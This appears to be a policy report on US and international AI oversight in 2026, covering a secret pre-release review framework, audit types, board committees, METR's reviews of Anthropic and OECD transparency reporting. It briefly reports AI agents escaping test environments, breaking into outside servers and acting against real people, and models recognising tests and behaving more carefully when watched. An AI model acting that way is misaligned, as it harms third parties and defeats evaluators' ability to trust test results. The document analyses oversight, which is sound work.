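The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, already ran a voluntary testing programme when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part. The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered access before and after public release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for informing the public of the results.

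The order moved the main decisions to the security agencies. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified benchmarking process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework for developers, with three steps:

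1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role. A model that crosses the threshold enters the review, but the order does not state what finding should delay a release or who would have to act on it. An earlier draft of the order set the access period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

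Thirty days is probably enough for cyber tests, which can run in parallel on computers. It would be much too short for a laboratory trial like the one on biological weapons that Anthropic supported. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short even for its own purpose, and that it would have gaps if major developers declined to join.

The agencies appear to have met their deadline. An official said in August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). But the White House decided to keep it secret, and the months since then have mostly been a fight over publication:

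- 7 August: Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It then sued, as Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, announced on 2 September.
- Early September: More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the text, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.
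- 15 September: Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms for companies, the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme.
- 30 October: The government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that it withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages.

The list of withheld records includes a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July 2026. The government withheld it under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal communications. The last exemption is a slightly odd fit for a finished text that companies are supposed to follow.

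De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. If this is true, the public now learns less from government testing than it did before the order, although the government may be testing more.

### The case for secrecy and the objections

There are good reasons to keep parts of such a review secret. A government report on how a model broke into a power company's network would show the next attacker how to do it. If the test questions were public, developers could train models to do badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the NSA can recognise. Developers also have to trust the government with unreleased models and trade secrets. De Mooy, a critic of the framework, accepts that review before release is reasonable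 in principle and that some technical detail should stay classified.

She argues, however, that the government can publish its rules while keeping its methods secret. American export controls have for decades used published limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, so a company could look up whether its product was covered even though the government's assessment methods were classified. For AI, she proposes publishing the categories of capability that trigger a review, a time limit on reviews after which release is the default, and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and the outcomes. AILuminate is a modest precedent, since MLCommons hides its official prompts but publishes the hazards and the grade boundaries.

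Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies have read the rules and that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Small developers can't prepare for a threshold they haven't seen. The choice of trusted partners also affects competition, because early access to a powerful model is valuable. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations had access in August, with no published criteria for joining them. Just Security warned in June that an ambitious use of the order could let the White House and a few developers control the market for new models.

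Another objection, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Developers' own frameworks have much the same defect. An important difference is that the NSA does not earn money from a release, but as an intelligence agency it may be interested in a model's offensive uses as well as its dangers. The Federation proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluations, with federal agencies keeping the final decision, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The extra step would take time, and the review lasts only 30 days.

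Critics also dispute that the scheme is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only", and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) uses similar language. The order supports the government's side by ruling out a mandatory licence, and De Mooy agrees that it gives officials no power to demand a model. But in the two months before the framework was finished, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. A developer that saw this happen to a competitor may reasonably conclude that declining a request is risky. The critics are more persuasive here than the wording of the order, although outsiders can't tell how much pressure the framework puts on developers without seeing its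 text.

On balance, the arguments for secrecy justify hiding the test questions and detailed findings. They are much weaker for the threshold categories, time limits and number of reviews, which would not help someone attack a power company.

### When a model recognises a test

The analysis so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Advanced models may detect that they are being tested, since test scenarios can look artificial. If a model then behaves more carefully than it otherwise would, testers will underestimate the danger. Running more prompts doesn't help, because the rule of three limits the failure rate only under test conditions. Even a thousand replies without a failure would provide little evidence about the model's behaviour with customers if it had detected every test.

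The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, it reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind that publication, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

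Making tests more realistic should make them harder for models to recognise, but it can also make them more dangerous. The AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the end of September, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring by staff or software, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Those limits are sensible, but they may make it easier for a model to tell that it is being tested.

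Monitoring models after release avoids part of this problem because it observes them in real use. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* criticised the administration's early plans for relying on a single laboratory check, and cited CAISI's own view that monitoring after deployment is crucial. Monitoring can catch failures too rare for any practical test to find, but it lets some of them happen. Monitors must also understand what a model is doing, and the institute's December findings suggest that this is getting harder.

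## Independent audits and oversight by company boards

Most of the evidence about a model's safety, such as test results and monitoring logs, stays inside the company that built it. Voluntary frameworks therefore increasingly call for independent auditors or evaluators to examine a developer's models or practices. But "audit" can refer to at least three different services, so a company that has paid for one can easily appear to have passed another.

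### Three kinds of audit

In certification, an auditor checks a company's AI management against a published standard. In a model evaluation, testers probe a particular model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. In a claims review, outsiders use internal evidence to check a claim the company has made about safety, such as that its models are unlikely to sabotage its research.

| | Certification | Model evaluation | Claims review |
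|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Policies, records and interviews with staff | The model's answers and actions in tests | Internal reports, logs and unpublished results |
| Can establish | The company has a management system and follows it | The model can do something dangerous, or did not do it in these tests | The company's evidence supports its claim, or fails to |
| Cannot establish | Any particular model is safe | The model will behave the same way in use | The company showed the reviewers everything that mattered |

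Suppose a developer states that its software monitors all its AI agents and alerts security staff within an hour if one attempts a break-in. A certifier would look for a monitoring policy, a manager responsible for it and records showing that somebody reads the alerts. An evaluator would test whether the agents attempt break-ins. A claims reviewer would ask for the logs, look for agents that the software missed, and perhaps stage a fake break-in to time the alert.

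In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI had monitors that would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but they were not running during those tests. A certifier could have confirmed that the monitors existed without noticing that they were off during the tests.

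### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

Companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, must have an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess risks and effects on individuals and society, run internal audits and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, event logs and suppliers. A company may leave out controls that don't apply to it but must explain why.

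ISO writes the standard and leaves certification to private firms, which the applicant pays. Reputable certifiers hold accreditation from a national body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. The certificate normally lasts three years:

1. The auditors read the company's policies, risk assessments and list of controls, and decide whether it is ready for a full audit.
2. They interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the policies. The company must correct any major failing before it gets the certificate.
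3. At least once a year, they return for a smaller surveillance audit.
4. Before the three years are up, they carry out a recertification audit.

A certified company can still release an unsafe model because it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. For example, a developer might decide to accept a model whose safeguards against weapons requests fail up to 5% of the time. It records the decision, a senior manager signs it, and testers measure a failure rate of 4%. The company has followed its procedure correctly, and a certifier who doubts the 5% limit cannot cite a stricter one because the standard does not set any. Certifiers also see only a sample of records. A certificate may cover only one product or department, so a buyer should check its scope before relying on it.

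Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. A year later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test that a contractor had accidentally connected to the internet. This doesn't mean the certifier made a mistake, since the certification didn't rule out such an accident. It is better evidence that a company will have someone responsible for investigating the accident and a procedure for correcting the cause.

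### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, six technology executives and President Trump signed an accord at the White House that makes outside scrutiny one of four "layers of controls and audits". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the White House pledges of 2023, are not on the list.

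Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises to have:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also makes sure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
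2. An internal team that checks the controls. It must have the power to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company corrects any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator. This outsider independently assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board. It oversees the teams that run the controls, and receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors.

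Listed companies organise their financial reporting in much the same way. Managers keep the accounts, internal auditors check them, an outside accounting firm checks them again, and a board committee oversees all three. This makes sense because a mistake or a lie has to get past several groups with different interests. However, accounting firms work to detailed public standards and publish a signed opinion, and the accord provides for neither.

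The words "as intended" also matter, because the company sets the intentions. If a developer intends its biology filter to stop half of all dangerous requests, a filter that stops half is operating as intended. An auditor could accurately report this, and the board committee could accept the report, while half of all dangerous requests still get through.

The signatories left these points open:

- Who qualifies: they did not define independence, so a company could choose a firm that also sells it other services. It may also choose between an auditor and an evaluator, whose work can be quite different.
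- What access: they set no minimum. One auditor might get live logs and another a slide presentation.
- What standard: they named none, beyond what each company intends its controls to do.
- What the public sees: the auditors report to the board committee, and no company promised to publish the reports.
- What follows a failure: companies should correct problems, but they did not agree to pause a model, tell the government or accept a penalty.

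Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency most likely to act against a company that misled consumers about its audits.

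Trump also said he would name an overseer for the accord within days, and spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The committee was less certain, since Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), reported only that he was considering one. As of early December, no known public record shows that he has appointed either.

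Supporters can point out that the accord is meant as a beginning. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, judged it a positive step in many ways but thought it left questions unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm. The four layers would probably help a company that wants to find its own faults, but they put little pressure on unwilling companies to look.

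### What a board committee can do

People tend to soften bad news as they pass it up through a company. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. A board committee that hears directly from the staff who run the controls is more likely to learn of such concerns in time.

A committee also needs the power to act on the information it receives. In September 2024, OpenAI said that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. The signatories of the Joint Commitment did not promise their committees this power, so a committee could meet the commitment's wording by only receiving reports and asking questions.

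Board oversight also depends on who chooses the directors. Directors usually count as independent if they are not executives and have no important business with the company. At Meta, however, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes through a special class of shares, so he can replace directors who displease him. An independent committee there can still inform and persuade him, but its members may lose their seats if they seriously disagree with him.

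### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has let outsiders review its safety claims several times. The best-documented case is the review of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One section deals with "misalignment in high-stakes settings", the danger that a model with access to important systems pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models as of 15 July as low, up from very low in February.

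Anthropic based its case on eight claims. It argued, for example, that its models were unlikely to be highly capable of doing harm covertly, and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts was very unlikely. If a model did have such a fault, the company thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. It also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, which may have caught some errors but was hardly an independent review.

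On 20 October, METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They could not search Anthropic's logs to check whether the report described the logs fairly. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not alter their conclusions.

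The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The verdict is much less reassuring than the word "low" suggests because it relies on the model's limited capability. That argument weakens with each more capable model, whereas an argument from strong safeguards might have carried over to later models.

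The reviewers also had examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published report would therefore have formed too favourable a view.

In May, METR (2026) had found a similar mismatch between evidence and conclusion when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed with it because later tests and experience supported it. Anthropic planned to revise its report in response.

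### Who pays, who publishes and who can end it

On 15 October, five days before METR's review appeared, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) links the arrangement to the Joint Commitment and says the company has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic provides their workspace and equipment. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

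Anthropic's test of independence is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR mostly meets the financial part of this test. It is funded by donations and has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Accenture's independence is less clear. It announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so it has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe.

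Concerns about auditors' independence go beyond payment. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too small and too close to the people it examines. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it. Still, friendly reviewers may go easier on a company without realising it, and outsiders would have trouble detecting this.

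*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the new terms. But Anthropic can still require METR to remove confidential information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, illustrates how much that right can matter. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative so that it wouldn't help other AI developers.

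METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is far better than undisclosed redactions because readers at least know where the gaps are. But they cannot judge the missing evidence themselves, and METR says much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

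As Gyges points out, Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it and end the arrangement. Doing so would be embarrassing, especially right after a critical report, which gives METR some protection. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. In most listed American companies, the board's audit committee must hire and oversee the outside accountants, so managers cannot simply dismiss a critic. AI companies could make their new board committees responsible for outside evaluators in the same way, without waiting for a law.

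Even an audit with these weaknesses can uncover facts that a company has missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had entered outside systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found some that the search had overlooked. These included a fourth incident, the one involving Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

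Auditors also depend heavily on the company's tools because there are too many transcripts for people to read. Six people who each read one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 668 years to get through 481 million. Anthropic used a first scan to pick out 9.2 million transcripts and then had Claude review those. An auditor who wants to rely on such a search has to test it, for example by hiding known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

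### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how safely employees can do so. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI that summer, working with about 1,300 transcripts, and METR published their findings on 26 August.

About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They published their letter to the company's leaders on 8 October. OpenAI replied the next day that it had "parted ways" with them after an investigation found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a "breach of trust".

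Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. He answered that "talking to METR" was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". He believes OpenAI dismissed all three because they put safety ahead of the company's "near-term interests".

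In the letter, the researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had weakened a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work depended on "a high degree of trust".

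Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its investigation or said which information the researchers mishandled. Both accounts may be partly true. An employee could break a rule on confidential information while trying in good faith to help an auditor, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly against someone whose disclosures it disliked.

Whatever the reason, other employees have cause to be more careful when METR next questions them. A company could reduce their fear of speaking openly by agreeing with the auditor in advance what staff may share, letting them speak to the auditor without a manager present, and sending disputes about disclosure to the board committee. The signatories of the Joint Commitment promised none of this, and legal protection for whistleblowers covers only some of these situations.

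### Levels of assurance

An audit can take an afternoon or a year, so several researchers have proposed grading them. Accountants already distinguish two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they do less work and report only that they found nothing to suggest the figures are wrong. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that the figures are right in all important respects. METR's "best guess" about Anthropic was closer in spirit to limited assurance.

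Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI who now heads an institute that promotes AI auditing, proposed a more detailed scale with more than two dozen co-authors in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Their four AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in how much an auditor has to take on trust:

- Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period, and resembles the better outside evaluations that companies already commission. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides.
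- Level 2 requires deeper access to unpublished information and more attention to the organisation as a whole, so that the auditor can check more of the company's statements.
- Levels 3 and 4 are for cases where the auditor must be able to detect deliberate deception. At the top, verification is continuous and strong enough to support an international treaty.

Brundage and his co-authors recommend Level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The highest levels require methods that nobody has fully developed yet.

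In the earlier example of a developer that claims to watch all its agents, a Level 1 auditor might read the company's description of its monitoring and run some tests on a system the company had set up. At Level 2, the auditor could choose which logs to inspect, interview the engineers and check whether the monitors also ran during internal tests. At the highest level, the auditor would need a permanent record of the company's computer activity that the company could not alter or bypass. This would cost much more, and the auditor's own systems would become an attractive target for spies.

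METR's October review, based on one document, would rank near the bottom of this scale. The six-person team inside Anthropic may reach Level 2 in some areas. These placements are rough because METR did not design its work around the scale.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), by Aidan Homewood and colleagues, examines checks on whether a developer follows its own safety framework. It sets out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for each question, such as who conducts the review, what information they see and what the public learns. A company could then give reviewers very deep access while almost nothing is published, which is roughly what happened in METR's November assessment. A single grade might hide that combination.

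METR (2026) argued in its June progress report that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment than reviews of a single model at its public release. Company-wide assessments can cover models still in internal use and weaknesses in monitoring that affect several models at once.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standard claims about risk that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra was one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but she wrote in a personal capacity. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Assessors of misalignment have no equivalent of the invoices that accountants use to check sales figures.

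Cotra proposes making more of the evidence public so that other researchers can debate it and eventually develop standards. Anthropic replies, in effect, that some evidence would help malicious users or competitors, and that trusted evaluators can examine it on the public's behalf. The company has a good case for withholding a method of getting past its weapons filters. Its case is weaker for withholding evidence that would only help competitors, especially when reviewers consider that evidence central to their verdict.

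## Public reporting and the sharing of incident information

Cotra's case for making more evidence public depends on the assumption that people will read it and act on it. The G7 governments made the same assumption in the Hiroshima code of 2023, as did the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, in its questionnaire for the code. Companies describe their practices in a common format and are not fined for poor answers. Buyers, researchers and journalists are supposed to compare the answers and press companies that lag behind to improve.

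### How disclosure could work without penalties

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how competition can push companies to disclose even unflattering facts. Suppose four suppliers' chatbots give dangerous answers to 1%, 2%, 3% and 6% of the questions in a shared test. If nobody publishes a result, a hospital choosing a chatbot has to assume the average of 3% for each. The best supplier therefore gains by publishing its 1%. The average for the other three is then about 3.7%, so the supplier with 2% publishes too. That raises the average for the last two to 4.5%, so the supplier with 3% also publishes. The hospital can then tell that the remaining supplier has the worst result.

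The argument depends on some demanding conditions. Suppliers have to measure the same thing in the same way, and a supplier that lies has to face a real risk of being caught. Buyers have to know that the reports exist and notice which suppliers have not published one. They also need another supplier they can switch to, which a hospital with all its records on one company's cloud may not have.

Buyers also care mostly about harm to themselves. A hospital has a strong reason to avoid a chatbot that gets doses wrong, but much less reason to pay extra for one that is harder to use in a cyberattack on someone else. For risks to third parties, disclosure depends more on researchers, the press and governments.

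### The eleven actions of the Hiroshima code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions. The grouping below is not the G7's, and the last column lists what someone outside the company could check.

| Group | Action | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | 1. Test for risks and reduce them, before and after release | Very little |
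| Managing risk | 2. Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release | Whether the company has a bounty scheme or a way to report faults |
| Managing risk | 6. Protect model weights, servers and data | Very little |
| Managing risk | 11. Manage data quality, and protect personal data and copyright | Very little |
| Informing others | 3. Report each system's capabilities, limits and proper uses | Whether every significant release has a report with the listed contents |
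| Informing others | 4. Share information and report incidents | Only what the company makes public |
| Informing others | 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | Whether the policies are public and up to date |
| Informing others | 7. Mark AI-generated content where feasible | Whether the marks and a detection tool exist and work |
| Wider aims | 8. Give priority to research on safety and social risks | Published research, but not its priority |
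| Wider aims | 9. Build systems that help with climate, health and education | Hardly anything measurable |
| Wider aims | 10. Help develop technical standards and use them | Which standards the company says it follows |

The G7's Action 3 is the easiest to check. It asks for a transparency report on every significant new release, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and red-teaming results. A journalist could list a company's releases and look for the reports, although neither the G7 nor the White House defined "significant".

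Much of the G7 code repeats the White House pledges, at times almost word for word. The G7 expanded the list of risks to include threats to democratic values and the danger of a chain reaction that affects "an entire city". It also said that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Taken literally, this is stricter than anything in the White House pledges, but the G7 gave no way to tell when a risk is substantial. Phrases such as "as appropriate" soften most of the other actions.

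### The OECD's questionnaire

The G7 governments promised in the code to develop tools for monitoring whether organisations follow it. They gave this work to the OECD in March 2024. The first version, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections, each linked to particular actions in the code. The sections cover finding risks, managing them, transparency about systems, governance and incidents, marking AI content, safety research, and benefits to society.

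The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes the procedure for the current version:

1. An organisation in an eligible country answers every question and attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
2. The OECD checks that the country is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work. It may ask for supporting material that stays private, but it does not assess whether the answers are true.
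3. The OECD publishes the report in full on its website. If the organisation has also committed to the code, the OECD lists it under a special Hiroshima brand, which is neither an endorsement nor a certificate.
4. The organisation files again at least every twelve months.

The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand's page for missing the yearly update, knowingly giving inaccurate information or acting against its own report. This is the scheme's closest equivalent to a penalty. But because the OECD does not verify the answers, someone else would usually have to discover the discrepancy first.

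The first version's questions on incidents are undemanding, and a developer could answer them all fully and truthfully without mentioning a single incident. The OECD asked whether an organisation uses incident reports to find risks, keeps records of how it responds and shares information with others or the public. It did not ask how many incidents there had been, how serious they were or how long the company took to notice them.

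### From the pilot to the second version

Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft of the OECD's questionnaire between 9 July and 6 September 2024, according to the Italian G7 presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD opened the final version for responses on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline of 15 April. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names thirteen companies that had committed to take part. Twelve of them filed in April, and Amazon's report is dated 31 October.

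The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the first 19 organisations to report, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, seven large Japanese companies, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. By the end of 2025 there were 25 reports. That December, the G7's digital ministers asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP, a non-profit, has welcomed the reports but wants the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law.

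The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, with smaller firms particularly in mind. Several questions now combine tick boxes with free text, and model developers, application developers and deployers can each focus on the questions that fit their role. OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to complete the framework. Fewer than half of them had a report on the website by the end of November.

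On 30 November the OECD listed 60 reports, 35 of them from 2026. They come from 44 organisations, because 16 of the 25 that reported in 2025 appear to have reported again in 2026. The other nine, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, had not reported for more than a year.

Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have never filed, although Mistral was one of the companies that pledged in May. No Chinese developer has filed either, but organisations based in China are ineligible. An organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. This rule also excludes organisations based in the United Arab Emirates, so G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute can't file, although both signed the Seoul commitments.

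Under the economists' model, Meta and xAI should lose customers for this kind of silence. There is no public sign that they have, and most buyers have probably never heard of the questionnaire.

### What researchers found in the reports

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), a study for the OECD, analysed 20 of the 2025 submissions. According to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the study, larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Larger firms were piloting watermarks and similar tools, but few others had adopted them.

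Companies that sell to consumers often published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. These contracts can serve customers well, but researchers and journalists never see them. In *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier review of the first 19 reports, the OECD found that disclosure about training data was inconsistent, with more gaps among companies that sell to businesses. Several companies were publishing incident updates and had joined schemes to share information about threats.

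Many participants said that writing the report was useful in itself because technical, legal and executive teams had to agree on who was responsible for what. The trade journalist Hersey (2025) noticed in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that companies cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of the work they reported to a voluntary scheme may therefore have been preparation for binding law.

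The most thorough outside assessment of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework came in January 2026 from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and its partners. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, interviewed people involved and collected 110 survey responses. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn and mailing lists, so the survey is a poor guide to what the industry as a whole thinks. Even among these respondents, who were probably more interested than most, about half knew of the framework but not in detail. Brookings disclosed that Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to it and said the money did not influence the findings.

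Bogen and colleagues found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and length had little relation to a company's importance in the field. They list Anthropic's report at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60, while MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22.

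Most answers were also general. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. The large developers tended to refer readers to their other documents, which they can change at any time. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the most scrutiny may give fewer details, even though they are the best able to provide them.

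### Two answers to the same question

The first question in the 2025 version shows the difficulty. The OECD asked how an organisation defines or classifies the risks of AI.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's Preparedness Framework. Under this framework, OpenAI tracks several categories of risk and scores its models on capability and on the risk that remains after safeguards. A model that scores "High" on capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk.

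In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), from the same day, Microsoft begins its answer by stating that it is committed to shared expectations for transparency, that submitting the report fulfils one of its voluntary commitments, and that the frameworks overlap a good deal in what they expect.

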